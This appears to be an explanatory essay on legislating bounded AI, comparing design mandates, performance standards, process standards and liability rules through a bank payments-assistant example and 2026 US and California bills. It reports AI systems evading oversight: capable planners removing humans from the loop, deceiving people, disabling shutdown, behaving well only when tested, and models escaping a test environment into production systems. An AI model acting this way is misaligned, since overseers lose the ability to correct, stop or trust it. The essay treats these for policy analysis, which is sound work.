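# Requiring bounded AI by law: design mandates compared with performance standards

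## What bounded AI is and the kinds of rule that could require it

A bounded AI system is one whose makers or users have deliberately limited its power to act without a person's decision. A chatbot that can draft an email but not send it is bounded, and so is a purchasing assistant that must wait for a manager to approve each order. A government that wants such limits can write a law that prescribes the system's design, sets a result the system must achieve in tests or in use, regulates how the developer manages risk, or leaves the design alone and makes the firm pay for harm. Regulators of pipelines, cars, food and factories have chosen among these kinds of rule for decades and supplied most of the vocabulary for them.

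### Models, scaffolds and agents

A model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is the product a developer builds around one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, cites GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and permissions and runs it over repeated turns.

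An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with little human involvement. It acts through tools, which are pieces of software the model can call on, such as a web browser or a connection to a payment network. The model proposes a step, and the software around it, called the scaffold, carries out the step with a tool and feeds back the result. This repeats until the task is done. The same model can therefore be used in both a chatbot and an agent, and it may behave differently in each. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot. A regulator who examined only the model would miss this difference.

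There are two main ways to bound such a system. A tool-only system returns answers or drafts and cannot carry out actions itself. (The name means that the AI serves as a tool, not that it has tools.) An approval-gated system may propose actions but cannot carry out specified ones until a person approves them.

A tool-only design limits a system's agency, and an approval gate limits its autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed the agent to operate without its user. A program that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while an agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Their central claim is that developers can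 set autonomy separately from capability, because even a very capable agent acts with low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. If they are right, a law could bound a system without requiring anyone to build a weaker model.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish two ways a workflow can pause. At a checkpoint, it stops at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced. In escalation, the agent stops when it assesses that it should not go on alone. Only the checkpoint is fully an approval gate, because under escalation the system's own assessment determines whether a person sees the action at all. Safin and Balta also observe that approval does not make an action reversible. A clerk can easily amend a draft record, but a payment is hard to undo whoever authorised it. Legislators cannot simply borrow a published scale to draw these distinctions,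 because the scales conflict. Of those that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out, one uses "consultant" for the AI's role and another uses it for the user's.

A bounded design usually costs more to run because someone has to spend time reading and approving. The action also waits until that person gets to it, and some customers will buy the product that finishes the job unaided. Safin and Balta describe the extreme case, in which a person feeds documents to a model and copies its answer by hand into the next system. They judge its viability as an agentic deployment to be negligible, because the friction is high and the gain small. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a 2025 chapter on AI and markets, describes development as shifting towards agents that form and execute complex plans on their own. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 law paper, says companies push agentic ability because it is profitable. These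 judgements concern incentives and do not measure what an approval step costs.

### Four kinds of rule

In *Rule Design* (2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts rules along two dimensions. A rule can command means, requiring the firm to take or avoid some action, or ends, requiring it to achieve or avoid some result. Its target can be narrow ("micro"), meaning one link in the chain of causes that leads to harm, or broad ("macro"), meaning the harm itself. Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of rule.

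| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | Design mandate | Performance standard |
| Broad target | Process standard | Liability rule |

The oil and gas industry has all four. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, studied its regulators in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). Under one design mandate, US and Canadian regulators require pipeline operators to install cathodic protection, a low-voltage current that engineers trust to control corrosion on the outside of steel pipe.

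Pipes can also split under too much pressure. The operator can reduce this risk in many ways, including through the type of steel, the thickness of the wall and the method of fabrication. The US pipeline regulator sets a performance standard for this risk. It gives a formula for the maximum safe operating pressure, and the designer may choose any combination of these measures that keeps the pipe within the limit.

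Excavators and ploughs also damage pipes, and the risk depends on who lives and digs nearby. So the regulator requires each operator to write and follow its own damage prevention programme, which might include protective casings, patrols of the route or public awareness campaigns. This is a process standard because it requires acts of management, such as analysing and planning, but lets the operator choose the physical precautions.

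The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the same study, gives the Oil Pollution Act as an example of a liability rule. The act imposes financial consequences on offshore operators when oil spills, and it contributes to safety through the precautions operators take to avoid paying.

The National Academies note that some professionals use "performance-based" for what is really a process standard. A law called performance-based may therefore not require any level of performance.

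### From design to performance

The line between the two narrow kinds of rule is less sharp than in the table. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead 2002) summarises a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies, who thought of design and performance standards as the ends of a spectrum based on how much discretion the firm keeps. For example, a rule that a railway must stop trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view lets the railway decide how far to cut. A rule that it must keep all plants at least three feet from the track also states a result, but leaves it little to decide.

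A government can limit what comes out of a car's tailpipe or require a particular type of catalytic converter. The Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, uses this example to explain the difference between performance and design standards. But when the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one of its exhaust limits by nearly 90 per cent in 2007, most engine manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters, because nothing else then available could meet the limit. The National Academies conclude that such a standard is, in the short term, as constraining as an order to use the technology. The White House budget office has called it misleading to describe a rule as a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to meet it, a remark that Lori Bennear and Coglianese quote in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*.

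In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), which the Mercatus Center quotes, a US court similarly observed that requiring that a driver be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring that the vehicle have lights.

Even then, one difference remains. If somebody invents a better device, a firm can adopt it at once under a performance standard, but under a design mandate the regulator must first grant a waiver or amend the rule. Design mandates also vary in how much choice they leave firms. An order to install "monitoring technology" leaves far more choice than an order to install a named sensor. Many rules combine a design mandate with a performance standard, for instance by requiring relief valves that open at a stated pressure.

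### A payments assistant under each rule

Suppose a bank's customers send it 10,000 payment instructions a day in ordinary language, such as a request to pay the builder the second instalment on Friday. The bank uses an AI assistant to work out the payee, account and amount from each message. In the bounded version, the assistant adds a draft payment to a queue, and a clerk checks the draft against the message and releases the money. In the autonomous version, the assistant executes the payment itself. Both versions can run on the same model, but only the autonomous version's scaffold holds a credential for the payment network.

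If a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each draft, the bounded version takes about 83 hours of clerks' time a day, or eleven full-time clerks. Allowing only five seconds a draft would reduce that to two clerks, so the cost of the bound depends heavily on how carefully clerks have to check. Instructions that arrive in the evening also wait until morning, while a rival bank with an autonomous assistant can advertise instant payment.

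A legislature could write any of these four rules for the bank:

| Kind of rule | Rule for the payments assistant |
|---|---|
| Design mandate | The assistant may write payments only to a queue and may hold no credential that releases money. A clerk must release each payment. |
| Performance standard | In an official test and in every month of use, no more than one instruction in 100,000 may end in a payment that the customer did not order. |
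| Process standard | Before launch, the bank must analyse how the assistant could misdirect money, choose and document its controls, and test them. An outside auditor must review the plan every year. |
| Liability rule | The bank must refund every payment that the assistant misdirects and pay a penalty of the same amount. |

Only the design mandate excludes the autonomous version outright. Under the performance standard, the bank may make one wrong payment every ten days. If the model misreads one instruction in 2,000, it will make fifty mistakes in that time, and the bank must catch forty-nine of them. The bank could hire clerks, buy a better model, or have a second model check the first. The process standard and the liability rule give the bank the same choice but specify less about how safe the outcome must be.

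The legislature could tighten the performance standard to say that no payment may leave the bank unless a clerk has decided on it. This rule still states a result and names no particular software, but only an approval gate can satisfy it. A performance standard therefore leaves the bank a real choice of means if the legislature wants few misdirected payments, but a requirement that a person decide already settles most of the design.

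Past experience gives no general ranking of the four. Writing in The Regulatory Review, Bennear and Coglianese knew of no systematic study that compared a uniform performance standard with prescribed means for the same problem. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese 2019), a briefing on the National Academies study, still reported little systematic evidence. The choice therefore has to rest on the particular case, and for bounded AI it depends mostly on three questions.

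The kinds of rule differ in what the regulator must be able to observe. To enforce the design mandate, an inspector has to establish that the assistant holds no credential and has no other route to the payment network. To enforce the performance standard, the inspector has to count wrong payments, which is hard when errors are rare. An assistant that errs once in 10,000 instructions, ten times the permitted rate, would still have more than a one-in-three chance of completing a full day's test without a mistake. A process standard requires staff who can judge the quality of a risk analysis, and the National Academies found that the US pipeline regulator had trouble hiring and keeping such people. Under the liability rule, the authorities need only trace harm to the assistant, but they do so after the money is gone.

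Firms may game any of these rules by meeting its letter while defeating its purpose. Under the design mandate, a bank could keep its clerks but have them release the queue without reading it. Under the performance standard, it could tune the assistant to the official test. Process standards can produce what Coglianese calls "window dressing", where managers go through the motions of planning. A firm that faces only liability may bet that no accident will happen, or that bankruptcy will cap what it owes.

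The design mandate requires every bank to pay the clerks for as long as the rule stands, unless it contains an equivalence clause, which lets a firm use a different design if it proves the result is equally safe. Under the other three rules, the bank will keep its clerks only while they are worth their wages, and they become worth less as models improve. When the model errs once in 2,000 instructions, 83 hours of checking can stop five wrong payments, but when it errs once in 100,000, the bank pays for 833 hours of checking to stop one.

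## The case for prescribing the design

Most people who want the law to prescribe an AI system's design worry that a very capable system could escape human control. A bank can count misdirected payments and refund them, but an escape might happen only once, and nobody could make up for the harm. These people doubt that performance standards or liability rules would work here, because a performance standard requires a result that somebody can test, and a liability rule requires a defendant who can still pay afterwards.

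### The argument against building long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, make the argument most compactly in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024.

Cohen and colleagues start from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to act in ways that earn more of it. They argue that an advanced system given the objective of maximising a reward that people can withhold has a strong incentive to "take humans out of the loop" if it gets the opportunity. The bank in the earlier example might reward its payments assistant for every payment that a customer later confirms as correct. A far more capable assistant could collect more reward by taking over the database of confirmations than by reading instructions carefully,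 and more still by preventing the bank's staff from correcting the database.

Cohen and colleagues think the same incentive arises for long-term planning agents in general, meaning systems that choose between plans by how well each serves some goal over a long period. Whatever the goal, a person who can switch the system off may prevent it from succeeding, so a plan that removes this person's power will often serve the goal better. Such a plan can include deceiving people. This matters little in a weak planner, which could not carry out the plan, so the proposal covers only "sufficiently capable" planners. They worry most about systems that plan over long horizons far more effectively than humans.

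Testing each system and banning only those that misbehave may not be safe or reliable, because a test of whether a system would escape human control has to give it a chance to do so. A capable system may notice if the chance is fake and behave well, while a real chance may itself lead to the loss of control. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen works, presents this as the central dilemma. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that an agent might pass a test by acting harmlessly until a set date, by which time its developer will have deployed it, or by misbehaving only when its supervisors are unaware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which is some evidence that a system could recognise a fake chance to escape.

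Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planners, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Controlling these resources, which presumably include large amounts of computing power and large pretrained models, gives a regulator a way to monitor development before a forbidden system exists. The ban does not require a particular architecture, so a developer could still build an equally knowledgeable system as long as the system did not choose its outputs for their long-term effect on a goal.

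Critics dispute that training a system with reward gives it a motive to seek reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that a trained system need not have reward as its goal. If he is right, the incentive exists in systems that maximise reward, but not necessarily in every system trained with it. The broader argument about planners would still hold, because it requires only some long-term goal. But the regulator would then have to find out which systems have one.

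### Rare catastrophes and what a regulator can measure

Another argument for design rules comes from regulatory theory and applies even if no system deceives its examiners. A performance standard works only if the regulator can observe performance, and catastrophes are too rare to observe. Suppose a legislature wants 95 per cent confidence that a type of system causes a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If catastrophes occur independently and at a constant rate, the regulator would need about 30,000 years of operation without one, for example a thousand copies running for thirty years. It would have to let the systems run for all that time before knowing whether they met the standard. Developers replace their models long before that, and the count would start again with each new model. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so a thousand copies provide much less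 evidence than a thousand independent systems would.

Inspectors can check compliance with a design mandate before any harm occurs. A pipeline inspector can check that an operator has installed the required cathodic protection, and an AI inspector could likewise check a system's credentials, even if those credentials would rarely lead to a disaster.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), however, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer reserve prescribed technology for problems where the regulator knows a measure that works and firms are similar enough for it to suit them all. Where firms differ and their performance is hard to observe, Coglianese and Lazer favour making them plan and manage the risk themselves. The rarity of catastrophe therefore counts against performance standards, but it does not settle the choice between a design mandate and a process standard of this kind. Supporters of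 a design mandate must also claim to know a design feature that prevents the harm. Cohen and colleagues propose one, arguing that a system that does not plan towards a long-term goal has no reason to remove the people who might obstruct it.

### What three proposals would require or forbid

Other researchers have proposed limits at different layers of the system. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, focus on the scaffold. Their paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks systems by how much of the program the model's output controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays or processes the output. At successively higher levels, the output selects a branch of the program, chooses which tools to run and with what inputs, and determines whether the program continues. At the highest level, the model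 writes new code and the system runs it. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that risks to people grow as people hand over control. They cite a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people caught the error by cross-checking.

They would forbid only the top level and prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. Taken literally, though, their ban would now cover some ordinary products. Coding assistants routinely write and run programs, and many do so in a sealed-off environment and ask permission before they touch anything outside it. A law on this model would have to forbid running new code without such constraints, since a ban on running any new code would also cover harmless cases.

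In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, proposes regulating AI systems according to what they can do. He would place the heaviest duties on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. These duties include strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable care. Systems that clearly lack one of the three properties would get lighter treatment. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be highly intelligent, but it is narrow and takes no action, while a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives.

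Aguirre's plan also includes an outright ban on training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations or running one faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. These limits would apply regardless of a system's architecture, which would determine only how heavy its developer's burden is.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes changing the model itself. Its "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would pursue no goal in the world. To keep it that way, the researchers propose a training objective that does not depend on real-world interactions, so that training never rewards an answer for its effects.

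They also propose restricting the system to counterfactual questions, because a public forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money, which then causes the bank to fail. A system rewarded in training for accurate public forecasts might therefore learn to make forecasts that come true because people read them. If it is instead asked what depositors would do if nobody saw the forecast, it gains nothing by influencing them.

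The researchers foresee three uses for the Scientist AI: speeding up scientific work, helping to build safer advanced AI, and acting as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate were too high. A law requiring this guardrail would prescribe a component but still allow the agent, so it would be much weaker than a ban on agents. The researchers call for investment in the approach but do not draft a mandate. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI.

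### The bills of 2026

American legislators have taken up parts of these ideas. On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. Lieu explained that the world is moving "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", as quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

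Under the sponsor's draft of 13 July, the Department of Homeland Security would have to oblige large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The duty falls on a company that offers others an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company must also report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The draft lists four kinds:

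- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, he or she may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and can go to court, but its request does not suspend the order. Disobeying an order can cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million.

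This is a loose design mandate because it requires a shutdown capability but does not specify a mechanism, and the department's published standards for shutdown would be voluntary. It also does not bound a system by requiring a person's decision before the system acts. The bank's autonomous assistant could keep releasing payments by itself as long as the company that made it could turn it off. Cohen and colleagues would also expect a capable planner to try to disable the shutdown mechanism. The draft treats such an attempt as a reason to intervene, but this helps only if the mechanism still works.

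The draft also excludes events within "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. That exclusion could matter for incidents like the one in July, when experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill, although Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft predates the breach's disclosure by three days. The draft does not state whether an event that begins inside a test and ends in another company's computers counts as a covered incident. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which suggests that an escape would count, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined.

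Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, plans to go further with a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna supplied. His bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that on their own rewrite their central goals or alter their containment and shutdown controls. Developers would have to wait until federal safeguards are in place and a new agency has approved the work. The agency would license the training and deployment of models and set standards for kill switches, sealed test environments and air gaps, which physically separate a computer from outside networks. Employees who disable such safeguards would face criminal penalties. The plan also includes resident auditors and compulsory liability insurance, so it combines design mandates with process standards and liability.

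Several other bills, some narrower and some broader, also forbid a class of system. According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit AI from using lethal force without human input and from launching a nuclear weapon on its own. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit systems whose capability exceeds a legal limit.

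None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. On 18 November, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed Khanna's bill as planned. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise, he will have to introduce it again.

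Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Khanna's plan depends on licences, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, 2026). Lieu's bill requires no licences and has a Republican co-sponsor, so it probably has the better chance of becoming law.

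### Whether a safe and useful design exists

Opponents can fairly reply that nobody has yet shown a bounded design to be both safe and useful at the level of the most capable current systems. The Scientist AI paper sets out a research programme whose methods aim to reduce the risk that agency emerges but do not guarantee that it won't. A mandate that covered only the model would also miss agents built around it. A few lines of scaffold could turn even a perfectly passive answering system into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the step most likely to achieve some goal and carrying out each answer.

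If tests cannot reveal that a capable system is hiding a long-term goal, they also cannot prove that a Scientist AI has none. Its developers would have to rely on how they built it: what training rewarded, what questions the system accepts and what it has the means to do. Supporters of design mandates can accept this, since a design mandate regulates those things, but they cannot then point to good behaviour as proof that their preferred design works.

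Usefulness is easier to show, at least in part. The first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, could only answer in text, and a vast number of people used it. It is still unclear whether a system without agency can do the work that customers now buy agents to do.

Cohen and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable planners are too dangerous to build, whether or not anything can replace them. Their ban would give up every benefit that only such planners could deliver. How much of that benefit is worth giving up depends on the probability of losing control, which is almost impossible to measure because the event is so rare. People therefore disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

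Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would not place the whole burden on developers. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that, in a legislative outline of 30 November 2026, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Khanna would instead forbid self-improvement until an agency approves it. To address the fear of foreign rivals, Khanna would have the administration seek enforceable agreements and targeted export controls. If those failed, a domestic ban would protect the public only from domestic developers.

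### Whether a mandate would fix the wrong design

A legislature that prescribes a design may also choose a bad one and be slow to replace it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that a mandated kill switch could become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet and then stop improving on. A required component can itself cause harm. If a power grid comes to depend on an AI system, shutting the system down suddenly might be worse than leaving it on. The draft Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider this danger and whether to mandate slower measures, such as throttling the system or moving its work to a backup.

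Thresholds also become outdated. The draft measures a system's computing power by its price at current cloud rates, so if the price halves, a developer can use twice as much computation and stay exempt. The department would have to update its definitions every year, which makes an outdated rule less likely. But officials would have to judge a fast-moving technology correctly each time, and they would have only 90 days to write the first rules.

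Banning one kind of system restricts developers less than requiring a single architecture, which rules out all others, including any better one invented later. A ban on capable long-term planners leaves developers free to try everything else. It could still prove too broad if researchers found a way to build a long-term planner that reliably defers to people. The ban that Cohen and colleagues propose would keep such a system illegal until legislators changed the law. Under Khanna's plan, an agency could approve a forbidden activity once safeguards exist. But an agency that shared Cohen and colleagues' doubts about testing could not grant approval based on test results alone, and would need to know how the developer had built the system.

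## The case for setting performance standards

Unlike the ban Cohen and colleagues propose, a performance standard would allow a capable planner that defers to people, if someone could show it was safe enough. The main argument for such standards is about cost, and American presidents have endorsed it for decades.

### The cost argument

*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), a Mercatus Center working paper, sets out the argument for performance standards. A firm knows its own staff, equipment and customers better than a regulator does, and firms differ. If the law sets only the required result, each firm can reach it in whatever way is cheapest, so the industry pays less for the same level of safety. Such a rule also still works when technology changes. A rule about visibility, for example, would let carmakers replace headlamps with infrared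 sensors.

Suppose two banks each use the payments assistant for 10,000 instructions a day, and it misreads one in 2,000. Under a design mandate, each bank pays clerks for 83 hours of checking a day. Under a performance standard of one wrong payment in 100,000, the first bank could install a second model that flags 2 per cent of drafts as doubtful. If the flagged drafts include 49 of every 50 mistakes, and the clerks correct every mistake they see, this bank meets the standard with 100 minutes of checking a day. The second bank's customers write less clearly and no checking model works well on their messages, so its clerks still check every draft. Customers of both banks get the protection the law requires, and the first bank saves nearly all the cost of checking.

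President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 instructed federal agencies to "specify performance objectives" where feasible, instead of telling firms how to comply. According to Montgomery and colleagues, every later administration up to 2019 reaffirmed the order or left it in place. President Obama supplemented it in 2011 with Executive Order 13563. Under that order, Bennear and Coglianese write in The Regulatory Review, agencies "must" use performance standards whenever feasible. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, describes performance standards as "generally superior to engineering or design standards". These instructions bind agencies, but Congress can still prescribe a design. They also rest more on theory than on measured results, because few studies have compared the two kinds of rule.

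Agencies often write design standards anyway. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that officials may find them easier to enforce, or may fear the consequences of a badly drafted performance standard. Firms may also lobby for a design that suits them. For example, if Congress required every AI agent to have a particular kind of guardrail, the companies that sell it would have a guaranteed market.

But performance standards can favour large firms, because each firm has to find a way to comply and then prove that it works. To be 95 per cent confident that a bank's error rate is below one in 100,000, a regulator would need to see about 300,000 payments in a row without a mistake. A bank with 10,000 payment instructions a day would reach that total in a month, but a small bank with 100 a day would need more than eight years. One clerk could check all of the small bank's drafts in 50 minutes a day,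 so the bank might well prefer a rule requiring that check.

The cost argument favours a tax on harm over a uniform standard. Bennear and Coglianese point out that firms differ in their costs of reducing harm, so a tax on each unit of harm can achieve the same total reduction more cheaply. For example, a charge for every misdirected payment would lead the banks that can prevent mistakes cheaply to prevent more of them. This works for payments because one bank's mistakes do about as much damage as another's. A tax would make little sense for an AI system's escape from human control, because nobody would accept one company's failure in exchange for another's extra care.

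### Requiring a system to stay within its authority

For bounded AI, the argument is that people want a system bounded so that it stays within the authority they gave it. The law should therefore require that result and accept any design that achieves it, agentic or not. A tool-only system would comply easily because it takes no actions. An approval-gated system would comply if the people approving its actions did their job. An autonomous assistant could also comply, perhaps by using a credential that limits it to small payments to payees the customer has paid before.

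An assistant that pays a builder the wrong instalment has made a mistake, while one that takes out a loan in the customer's name to cover the instalment has exceeded its authority. A legislature that cares about boundedness would have to count cases of exceeded authority separately from mistakes, however rare they were.

The economist David Hemenway, whom Montgomery and colleagues cite, divides a performance standard into a requirement, a criterion and a test. For a bounded AI system, the requirement would be to stay within its authority. The criterion might be that no more than one action in a million exceeds that authority, and the test might be a monthly audit of the system's logs. The test can become the expensive part. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent decades refining the test procedures for its limits on nitrogen oxides from engines, and manufacturers now employ teams of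 engineers to follow the procedures. An agency that tested AI agents would have to update its procedures as developers replaced the models every few months.

Performance standards also make it harder for a firm to blame the machine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-funded study of British and European regulation, describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this defence and held that whoever deploys such a system is responsible for what it does.

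In practice, regulators soften these duties. Many publish guidance and are more lenient with firms that follow it, and they find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure by a firm with good controls. Reed and colleagues conclude that an apparently absolute duty becomes closer to due diligence. Enforcement could therefore turn a standard that allowed one unauthorised action in a million into a duty to have sensible controls.

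### Regulatory markets and California's two laws

A government may lack the staff to run such tests itself. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and more effective methods, and the government would check their results and could withdraw their licences. This extends the cost argument from firms to regulators, since the state would no longer need to know the best way to supervise an AI company.

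California has adopted part of this structure. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. By 2028 the agency must set the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing it. An organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result.

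Unlike Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the law does not set a required outcome or require developers to buy verification. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves each applicant to propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and expressly states that no developer has to hire a verifier. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls his law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under an earlier version, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would have written minimum standards based on California law and advanced safety standards above them.

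A developer might still pay for an assessment, because a completed audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from its system. But because the state has set no level of safety against which to compare different verifiers' clients, competition could reward whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state from 1 January 2029 before offering or carrying out the audits it covers. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that could impair their independence. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Neither law sets a limit on autonomy for auditors to check, so a fully autonomous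 agent could pass an audit if the required controls were in place.

### What current standards and proposals measure

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to setting a performance standard. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that decide on access to education, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare each system's level of accuracy and how they measured it. In Hemenway's terms, the article contains a requirement but no numerical criterion. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

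Accuracy measures how often a system is right. Robustness, under the Act, is mainly resilience to errors and faults, which a provider can achieve with backups or a mechanism that stops the system when something goes wrong. Neither measures whether a person decides before the system acts, and the Act deals with human oversight in separate provisions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider robustness the better of the two for agents because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions, but they find that the Act's version largely leaves out agents that change their objectives or pursue a goal in ways nobody intended.

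New Zealand's building standards show the harm such an omission can do. They required buildings to be durable and stable but not weatherproof, and builders complied with cheaper materials that let in the rain. Tens of thousands of homes may have rotted as a result, according to a study that The Regulatory Review cites. Similarly, if a law set standards only for accuracy and robustness, developers could comply by building accurate, robust agents that act without anyone's approval.

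*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers use an agent's scores in performance evaluations to help set its premium, because past claims become outdated too quickly to predict losses. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market. The company is also behind AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents that covers areas such as security and reliability and includes testing for unsafe tool calls. This testing is closer to a test of boundedness than an accuracy score is, because it concerns what the agent does with its tools. But an agent can pass by making only safe calls, even if nobody approves any of them.

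Trout and colleagues want premiums to reflect the system's specifications and safeguards as well as its scores, and they recommend that standards bodies write prescriptive rules for agents. Their model is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity. So even when premiums already give firms a reason to choose the cheapest safe design, insurers may want to inspect the design.

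The American AI Security Act would require a government review of powerful models before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in Congress on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to these models for 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The agency would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, unless the agency missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace this review, which is a reason to doubt that a regulatory market could handle the gravest risks.

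The review would measure dangerous capability, which can exist without autonomy. A chatbot that can only answer questions might fail for explaining how to make a weapon, and an agent that empties bank accounts by mistake might still pass.

### Measuring work that has no right answer

Critics of performance standards object that nobody has agreed how to measure most of what agents do. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy can be measured only when there is a correct answer, and an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance must weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, with no single right result. Good performance on one task may also be a poor predictor of performance on another. When Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products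 in person.

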